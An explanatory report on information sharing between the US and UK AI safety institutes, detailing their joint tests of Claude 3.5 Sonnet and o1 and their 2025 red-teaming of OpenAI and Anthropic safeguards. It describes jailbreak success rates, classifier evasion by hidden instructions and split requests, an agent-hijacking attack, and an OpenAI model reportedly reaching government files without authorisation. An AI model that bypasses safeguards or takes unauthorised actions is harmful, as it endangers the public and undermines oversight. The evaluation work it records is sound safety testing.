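# Sharing confidential frontier model information among allied governments' AI institutes

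## The institutes and the information they hold

Several governments run institutes that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Britain and the United States set up theirs in 2023 and have since tested models together. The US AI Safety Institute (the US institute) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The UK AI Safety Institute (the UK institute) was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

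Institutes carry out some of their evaluations, called pre-deployment tests, before the developer releases the model. For these, the developer must give the institute things that outsiders do not normally see. Developer information is anything non-public that a developer gives an institute, such as access to the model, a document or an internal test score. Onward sharing is passing that information to another government's institute. Whether an institute may do so depends on the developer's permission, secrecy and export law, and lately the White House.

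### Founding and renaming

The prime minister announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that had started that spring with £100 million. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with others, including foreign partners. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for a decision to release one.

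The US institute followed in November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Both have since changed their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, which excluded bias and freedom of speech. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security agencies. Kyle told Parliament in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the name reflected priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts,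 including biased outputs, as one of four areas for early evaluation. Little changed for allies, since Kyle also promised that they would receive the institute's research. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the government broke up the institute's old department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

The American changes went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of rival countries. CAISI also represents American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American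 technologies by foreign governments". That last task is in tension with sharing, because an ally could use a test result to argue for regulation in its own country.

By October 2026 the US institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of 2025 almost word for word, apart from the new term, so this renaming seems to have changed little besides the vocabulary.

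Money and leadership probably matter more. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the US institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026, the US institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Britain's AI Security Institute says on its website that it has over 100 technical staff.

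### Access by permission

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that its institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems, and relied on pledges leading companies had already given the prime minister. The US institute works through voluntary agreements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

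President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a government review window before a model's release and for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's note *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers can still choose whether to take part. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a note by the law firm Alston & Bird, stresses that the order disclaims any authority to create licences or preclearance for AI models.

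Developers sometimes withhold a model from an institute. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1, while OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Developer consent is the developer's permission for an institute to receive, use, share or publish its information. A developer can agree to some of these and refuse the rest. Because supply is voluntary, a developer that dislikes who received its information can send less next time. This gives institutes a reason to be stricter about onward sharing than the law requires.

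Open-weight models are the exception. An institute can test one without permission because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. In 2026, the US institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### The memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding between the two governments. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the institutes intended to do under it:

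- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts.

The two governments also planned to build similar partnerships with other countries. Britain announced one with Canada the following month. A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), came later and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

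The official language uses "intend" and "explore" throughout, so the memorandum was more a statement of purpose than a set of obligations. The plan included only one joint test, meaning a coordinated evaluation of the same model by two or more institutes, whether or not they pool access, methods or raw results. That test was of a publicly accessible model, which raises few concerns about confidentiality. Later in 2024, the institutes went further and tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

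The two governments sounded more ambitious about information. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described sharing "vital information about the capabilities and risks associated with AI models and systems". But the reference to contracts limits this considerably. If a developer's agreement with one institute forbids onward sharing, the memorandum provides no way to override it, so a developer that did not sign the memorandum can still limit what the institutes share under it.

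### What the institutes hold

The most obvious kind of developer information is access to an unreleased model, such as GPT-6 Astra. Testers can have access without a copy, by sending prompts to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. If someone stole the login details, the developer would suffer first, because a rival could study its product before launch. If the model were good at hacking, the thief could also use it to attack others.

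A reduced-safeguard model is more dangerous to lose. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through. These protections hinder testers who want to know what a model could do if someone bypassed them, so the developer supplies a version with some or all of them removed. According to Edwards, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supplied such versions. A thief who obtained one would not have to get past the protections that had been removed. The harm would fall mostly on the public, who could be the victims of a cyber-attack or a weapon, and only secondarily on the company.

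The information also includes descriptions of safeguards, such as a document that explains which topics a filter screens for and when it blocks an answer. The UK institute's founding paper envisaged examining individual safeguard components as well as attacking whole systems, and such a document makes examining the components much easier. It would be just as useful to an attacker, and the damage from a leak could continue after the model's launch, because the released model may rely on the same filters until the developer rebuilds them.

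Institutes may also hold developers' internal results, such as a company's measurements of how much its new model helps a novice with a virology task. The UK government noted that in 2023 most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the leading companies, and no outsider could verify them. An institute that sees the internal figures can check them against its own. A leak would mainly hurt the developer, because competitors would learn how far it had progressed and perhaps how it tests, and the press might report a bad early score before the company had fixed the problem.

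The institutes also have confidential information of their own, chiefly their private test questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US institute's parent, opened a programme in July 2026 that grades models on data it keeps private. Institutes keep questions private because, once they circulate, they can end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability, which makes the test less useful to the institute and to everyone else who relies on the scores. Questions about weapons carry a further risk, since writing a good one may require knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

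A summary of test results can be safe to release even when the details are dangerous. In April 2024 the UK institute tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to drop its refusals, worked against their safeguards. It published that general finding, which the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) repeats. Releasing the exact prompts would embarrass the developer and give anyone a working method. Results on weapons could also show a hostile state what the testing government knows.

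Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for developers, which include notifying the government, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss stops short of this but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. If a report on such a case leaked before the flaw was fixed, the victim could suffer a second intrusion. A leak could also bring the developer lawsuits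 and bad publicity, so a company that expects leaks will report less.

Different parties own different parts of this information. Model access, safeguard descriptions and internal results come from the developer. Test questions belong to the institute, which can offer them to an ally without asking any company, though its own government's secrecy rules may still apply. Ownership of test results is mixed, because the institute produces them but needs the developer's access to do so. An incident report may also contain a third party's secrets.

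### Why an ally asks, and why the answer may be no

The simplest reason to ask for this information is that the risks cross borders. A model built in California can help a criminal in Manchester, and an attack on a British hospital can start anywhere. As a supplier of information, the UK institute accepted this point in its founding paper, which commits it to sharing its test results with other countries where the models will be used, provided this can happen "safely, securely and appropriately".

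Testing skill is also scarce. When Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's first chair, arrived in government in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. Reaching 30 took most of a year and a good deal of money, according to the AI Security Institute report. A smaller country may never hire that many, so a partner's findings would be more useful to it than access to a model it could not test well.

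Many allies also have no frontier developer at home. They cannot call in the company's managers, and they have little to bargain with. They rely on the developer's goodwill or on another government for anything they learn about a model before its release. Britain is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent.

A developer has reason to be reluctant about sharing even if it trusts both institutes. Each additional recipient adds staff and computers from which information can leak, and the second institute may have no contract with the developer. The developer may also worry that what it discloses candidly will end up with a regulator.

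Governments have their own reasons to delay an ally's access to models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico, in remarks relayed by Mint, that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. There is some logic in this, because whoever first sees a model that finds software flaws can start repairing their own systems. But the ally's systems stay unrepaired for longer, and the British government said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". By 12 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

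Two older rules shape such refusals. The first is originator control, used in intelligence work, under which whoever supplied information decides whether the recipient may pass it on. The UK institute could hold an American document for years and still need permission to show it to Canada. The second is the American rule on deemed exports, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export even when it happens inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a British tester therefore counts as an export whether it happens in London or in San Francisco, where the UK institute announced an office in 2024.

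## How the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were run

In June 2024, a few months after the UK and US governments signed their memorandum, the UK institute alone tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and sent the results to the US institute. By the end of that year, the two institutes had run what they called joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, although each institute ran its own tasks and wrote up its own findings.

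### The June 2024 transfer

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* presented the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stronger than Claude 3 Opus, until then the company's most capable model. The UK institute had tested a near-final version before the launch and shared the results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage of the model card in which Anthropic disclosed this. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure "a rare move". Hersey's understanding was that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the UK institute models by then, and that the institute would publish some of its results later.

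This was a simple form of onward sharing, in which one institute had access to the model and the other received the findings. The "results" in Anthropic's sentence could have been anything from a short summary to complete transcripts of the model's answers, a difference that matters a good deal to the recipient. Of the two institutes, Anthropic named only the British one as having tested the model before release. If the US institute had no access of its own, it could not rerun a test or try a stronger attack, and any weakness in the British institute's access also affected the findings the US institute received.

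The forum post argues that this access was as shallow as it could be, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and its model card described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A tester with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, later find. The claim about how shallow the access was is only a reasonable guess, since it rests on Anthropic's silence. The concern about missed abilities is sound, and it applies even more to an institute that only reads another's results.

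### Access, time and model versions

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI, as they were then known, published a technical report on it on 19 November (the Sonnet report). They published a second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) on 18 December (the o1 report), thirteen days after OpenAI released o1. The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before the model's launch.

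The institutes had "a limited period of access" to each model and did not publish the number of days. Staff spent part of that time running draft tests on a practice set of tasks, checking the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance, and adjusting the prompts and the software around it. Then they ran the full set. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. Practice runs give a fairer picture of what a patient user could achieve, but they take up limited time. The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. Both institutes expected users to find ways of improving the models' performance that the tests had missed.

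The institutes tested a pre-release version of Sonnet and warned that an updated version might give different results. The Sonnet report gives the model's release date as 10 October in one place and 22 October in another. The earlier date is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's identifier for the model contains the later one.

The tested version of o1 was further from the finished product. It lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, and it had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They made no claim about other versions, and noted that one better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. A low o1 score is therefore weak evidence that the released model lacked the ability being tested.

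The US institute also had a second, non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet. This reduced-safeguard model was "helpful-only", meaning that it would not refuse harmful requests. The institute used it as a grader, because an ordinary model might refuse to read and score a dangerous answer. The Sonnet report does not say whether either institute ran its ability tests on this version, or whether the UK institute had it. The US institute's access does show that by the autumn Anthropic was willing to let at least one institute use such a model.

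### Reference models, agents and disclaimers

The institutes ran the same tests on models that were already public, because it is hard to judge from a new model's score alone whether the model adds to the danger. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet, which was public by then.

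Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning it used software tools to work towards a goal in a series of steps. Both institutes used the same basic design. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of its tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the command in an isolated virtual environment, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished or used up its allowance.

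In the Sonnet test, the institutes tuned their agents particularly for the two Sonnet models to avoid underestimating the new one. A small lead over GPT-4o may therefore only reflect the tuning. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get more out of the same model.

Both reports include a disclaimer that nothing in them indicates whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial and warned against using the comparisons to choose between products.

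The table compares the main 2024 scores with those of the best reference model in each test. It omits biology and safeguards because the institutes measured them differently.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference | o1 | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (40) | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
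| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning | UK | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Scores are safest to compare within a single report, because the same model's results changed between the two. The upgraded Sonnet was the model under test in the first report and a reference model in the second. Its score fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks and rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks.

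### Biology

The US institute tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. It used five of the eight question sets: 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on planning the cloning of molecules, 108 on laboratory protocols, 181 on scientific figures and 244 on tables. The questions require reasoning that working biologists do, such as finding the mistake in a protocol. The institute preferred them to textbook questions because models already did nearly as well as experts on those, so a further gain would reveal little.

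The score was the share of correct answers. LAB-Bench had also tested PhD-level experts on the questions and let them decline to answer, while the institute forced the models to choose. To make the comparison fair, the institute credited the experts with the success rate of a random guess on each question they skipped.

The human experts had been able to use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so the institute gave the models similar tools. With these tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and did significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. Without the tools, it would have looked weaker than the experts on sequences too, which shows how much a finding about a model's danger can depend on how the tester sets up the test.

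o1 also matched the experts on tables but fell short on the other four sets. On cloning it reached the human level in one variant, in which the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. The institute then checked whether multiple choice flattered the models. It rewrote 200 sequence questions, from five categories, so that they required a free answer. Scores generally dropped, except in one category. Many of o1's wrong answers missed by one, for example 380 where the answer key had 379, so the drop probably overstates how much of the earlier score came from eliminating bad options.

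None of these tests measured knowledge of biological weapons. The US institute acknowledged in the Sonnet report that it had tested research skill rather than help with plainly dangerous work, and it was still unsure in the o1 report how the results translated into real risk. It suggested studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks with and without a model's help.

The UK institute published nothing on biology for either model. Both reports state that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The institute evidently had findings but gave no reason for withholding them.

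### Software and AI development

The institutes tested the models' skill at improving machine-learning models, partly because a model might help someone build a harmful one even if it cannot do harm itself. The US institute used MLAgentBench, a public set of thirteen tasks in which an agent must improve a machine-learning model, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. It left out four of the tasks because they came with little or no starting code.

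It converted each result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (best human result − baseline)

If a simple baseline program classifies 60% of images correctly and the best human entry 90%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 50%, because it is halfway between the two. The institute counted results below the baseline as zero and capped scores at 100%.

The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, the June version 46% and GPT-4o 23%. (The overview of the Sonnet report puts the best reference score at 48%, but the detailed results give 46%.) The institute found the 11-point difference between the two Sonnets statistically insignificant, because nine tasks are too few to establish it. In December it gave the agents ten attempts at each task instead of five, and 100 messages instead of 60. The December results list only eight tasks, although the accompanying text mentions nine. The June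 Sonnet's average fell from 46% to 30% despite the extra attempts and messages, so changes in procedure can affect scores on a benchmark this small as much as changes in the model.

The UK institute used its own collection of 14 groups of tasks and adapted just over half of them from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The tasks ranged from questions that take a person a few minutes to programming jobs that take hours. In one task, the agent had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys. Most tasks were pass or fail, and the institute counted a partly completed task as a success if it scored above 80%.

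In these tests, the upgraded Sonnet improved most in general reasoning, such as finding information on the web, where it scored 47%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 29% for the June version. Its software engineering score rose only from 64% to 66%. The UK institute disclosed that it had not attempted some tasks the planned number of times and might have recorded some technical failures as failures by the agent.

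o1 did much worse than the upgraded Sonnet at software engineering, with 50% against 67%. Part of this may come from the faults in the early version. On one group of tasks, in which the agent works with tools that may themselves malfunction, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. A newer model in the same series would hardly lose that much ability, so trouble with tools is the likelier explanation.

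### Safeguards

The institutes tested Sonnet's safeguards but not o1's. They did not explain why, though testing unfinished safeguards would have had little value for the public release.

The UK institute tested how often a jailbreak would get the model to comply with a harmful request. It drew requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and from a private set on criminal activity developed with suggestions from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It used attacks it had not tuned against the new model. One of them, based on a publicly known strategy, had worked almost every time on the June version. On the upgraded Sonnet, it succeeded on 77.8% of HarmBench requests in a single try and 97.8% within five tries, so the improvement over the June version offered little protection against an attacker who could try again.

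Some jailbreaks make a model compliant but also less capable, which would make the danger look greater than it is. To check for this, the UK institute also applied the attack to harmless science questions, and accuracy hardly changed, from 60.6% to 60.1%. The institute also tested Sonnet as an agent that could carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools. A simple template raised its compliance rate from 12.9% to 84.4%. One public attack worked better on the new model than on the June version, and another worked considerably worse.

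The US institute measured how useful the harmful answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or higher. These results depend on an automatic grader, which staff had adjusted against 50 answers they had scored by hand. The grader gave the same score as the staff on 32 of the 50 and came within one point on 47. The staff had scored those answers by intuition, without a written standard, so the averages are rough.

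These measurements complement each other because a compliant answer can still be useless. Together they show that known attacks could make the model give detailed help with harmful requests. Both institutes noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems.

### What a second set of tests added: hacking

The two institutes' work is easiest to compare on hacking, because both published scores for both models. The US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each, the agent has to break into a system or decipher something to find a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". The agent had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges it solved at least once.

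The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and no model solved any of the 16 that had taken longer than 75 minutes. Someone with only these results would conclude that the new model was no better at hacking than those already on sale, and would know little about why it failed the other challenges.

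The UK institute tested the models on 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. Experts had rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The levels included technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges at the non-expert level, compared with 82% for the June version and 52% for GPT-4o. It solved 36% of the 14 at the apprentice level, compared with 29% for the June version and 0% for GPT-4o. None of the models solved any of the few harder challenges.

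The new model was ahead on the British scores but level or slightly behind on the American ones. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the new model's lead at the apprentice level is a single task, five of 14 (36%) against four (29%). The standard error on the 36% score is about 13 percentage points by the institutes' own method.

The UK institute also added information that the totals do not show. Its ratings linked the scores to kinds of people, which helps a government judge whether a model could turn a novice into a competent attacker. Its private tasks were a check on memorisation, which a public set like Cybench cannot rule out. The models did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, which could be a sign of memorisation, but the UK institute took the results as some evidence that its broad conclusions did not depend on it.

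British staff also worked alongside the upgraded Sonnet on tasks it had failed, giving it hints or correcting its course. In one private task with three security holes, the model consistently found two but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, a cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another, staff gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. These failures point to a limit in execution that could not have been seen from success rates alone.

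The US institute used Cybench, which anyone can download and run on another model to compare scores. Others cannot do this with the British institute's 32 tasks, which are secret. Cybench also had more hard tasks, and only a few of the British ones went beyond the apprentice level.

Testing by a second institute mattered more for o1. On the US institute's Cybench tests, o1 solved 18 challenges, while the best reference models solved 14. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others had. On the British tasks, it did no better than the upgraded Sonnet. It scored 79% at the non-expert level, compared with Sonnet's 90%, and solved no task in finding or exploiting security holes that the reference models had all missed. If only the US institute had tested o1, a reader could easily have concluded that it was better at hacking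 in general. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the official summary, concludes more narrowly that o1 performed largely on a par with existing models, with extra ability in cryptography.

The UK institute's score for o1 on apprentice-level tasks is uncertain. The overview in the o1 report gives 46%, equal to the upgraded Sonnet's score, but the detailed results and the official summary both give 36%. The table above uses 36%, which appears more often, although no whole number of solved tasks out of the 13 that the institute listed at this level comes to 36%. If 36% is correct, o1 solved one or two fewer tasks than the upgraded Sonnet.

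### What "joint" meant

The tests were joint at least in the sense that the US and UK institutes both tested each model before its release. It is unclear whether they had equal access. They did not state whether they shared an account, tested on the same dates, or had exactly the same version. For example, the US institute used an unrestricted version of Sonnet for grading. The UK institute also used a language model to judge answers but did not identify it, so it may or may not have had the unrestricted version too.

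US AISI and UK AISI planned the testing together, and then each ran what they described as "independent tests". They wrote that they also worked together on methods and on how to interpret the findings. Each institute covered every domain and mostly used different tasks from the other's, though both used HarmBench to test safeguards. They used the same basic agent design, reference models and way of reporting uncertainty.

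In the safeguards test, the US institute ran four attacks on Sonnet, including a private attack that the UK institute had developed against the June version and a public attack that the UK institute had modified. The private attack succeeded on 77.8% of requests in the UK institute's test. The UK institute therefore gave its ally a working method for getting past a company's safeguards, which is among the more sensitive things an institute holds. But it had developed this method itself, so sharing it was different from passing on something that Anthropic had supplied in confidence.

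US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the shorter account that most people would have read, makes this exchange easy to miss because it describes the American attacks as publicly available. That description is roughly right for the techniques but wrong for the private British version.

The institutes must also have exchanged some results, since they could hardly have interpreted the findings together otherwise. The published record does not show how much they exchanged. It does not show whether either institute saw the other's full transcripts, or whether the US institute saw the UK institute's 32 private hacking tasks or its unpublished findings on biology. The June transfer does not indicate how much they shared in the autumn, because in June the US institute had only the British results to work from, whereas in the autumn it could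 test the models itself.

Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed transcripts of o1 and the reference models attempting the hacking challenges. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Output from an unreleased OpenAI model therefore reached at least two agencies besides the US institute. Its transfer to the British side is undocumented.

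Finally, the institutes issued a single technical report for each model and a summary that both posted. In the reports, they attributed almost every score to one institute or the other. They did not combine the scores or issue a joint verdict on either model.

MLex's press account, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), described the Sonnet exercise in similar terms. It put "joint" in quotation marks, called the testing parallel and quoted the institutes' own phrase, "separate but complementary tests". It also noted that only the American results on biology were public, which both reports confirm. "Parallel" slightly understates the collaboration, since the institutes used a common agent design and the US institute ran the British attacks. MLex also wrote that the two institutes had "shared results" for the first time, which is true of sharing with the public,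 but they had already shared results with each other in June.

The developers' own documents add little. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Sonnet mentions the joint testing but gives none of the institutes' results. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, the safety document that accompanied the launch, does the same and states that it does not include the institutes' evaluations. Both companies had received initial findings before launch, but the institutes did not publish their results until four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's. Until then, the public had to decide whether to trust the models without those findings.

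## American and British joint testing since 2025

The two institutes have published no joint report on an unreleased model since the o1 report of December 2024. Their only joint evaluation since then was in July 2026, of Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available to the public. In 2025 both institutes tested the safeguards of American models, some before release, but the companies wrote the detailed public accounts of that work.

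### Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 the institutes mainly measured what a model could do. In 2025 they looked for ways around a company's protections, told the company what they found, and tested again after it made changes. Both companies described the work on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the two institutes different jobs. The US institute examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped the institute learn how the system was built, and it later attacked the released version. Its staff found two new security flaws, which they first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an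 attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The UK institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse, in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It started in May 2025 and continued through the two launches, in July and August. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
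- reduced-safeguard versions of the models;
- the company's internal guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for harmful use;
- test set-ups with selected protections, including account bans, switched off.

The British testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests rather than one. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen messages for harmful content.

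According to OpenAI, the UK institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so the company would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. However, OpenAI published no success rates for the attacks on its biological safeguards. The institutes' report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had included such rates, so readers could judge that model's safeguards for themselves.

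Anthropic had both institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. Each institute tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, detailed content rules, and the classifiers' scores for each message.

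Testers could mislead early versions of the classifiers with false statements and hidden instructions. They also got harmful requests through by disguising them or breaking them into harmless-looking pieces, and they built software that automatically strengthened weak attacks. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. In one case it redesigned the safeguards instead, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack.

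It is hard to tell how much the institutes worked together on any of this. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the US institute's work as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praises the collaboration. Neither gives an example of anything one institute passed to the other.

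The "partnership" with OpenAI looks like two separate projects with the same company. The institutes had more reason to exchange findings at Anthropic, where both were attacking the same classifiers, but Anthropic credited the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without distinguishing between the two. It also referred to its "respective agreements" with them. Under such agreements, the developer can supply each institute directly, so neither has to pass on anything it received in confidence.

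### The technology agreement of September 2025

On 18 September 2025, six days after the companies published their accounts, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In one item of the text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the governments said they intended the institutes to work on best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

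The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The change of focus is clearer than the strengthening. The April 2024 memorandum provided for at least one joint testing exercise and for sharing information across the institutes' activities. The 2025 clause mentions neither, although a joint test could count as improving understanding of models. The governments also wrote that they did not intend to alter any existing agreement, so the 2025 text did not cancel the 2024 commitments.

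The deal is not legally binding and commits no money. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, so a dispute over farm products could delay cooperation on AI.

The United States suspended the deal within three months, in December 2025, and British officials blamed American demands in areas of trade unrelated to technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, cited the clause about the trade agreement. News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal* quotes him as saying that work could resume once Britain had made "substantial progress" on its trade commitments.

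The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that work had tentatively restarted on the nuclear energy part of the US-UK tech deal, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, adds that the parts on AI and quantum technology were not moving forward. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the revival as partial in late October, with no agreement on Britain's digital services tax or its online safety rules.

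The institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven months into the suspension, which suggests that they can cooperate without the deal.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

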